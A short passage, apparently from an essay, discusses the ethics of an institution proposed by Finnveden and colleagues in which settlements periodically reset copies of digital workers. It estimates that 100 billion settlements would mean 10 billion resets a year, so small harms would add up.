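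Finnveden and colleagues also say they want to know whether unscrupulous people could build such an institution. That is a good reason to study the methods whatever their ethics, but it doesn't help makers who want to treat their settlers well. If 100 billion settlements each reset one working copy every ten years, the lineage would carry out 10 billion resets a year, so even a small harm in each would add up to a very large one.
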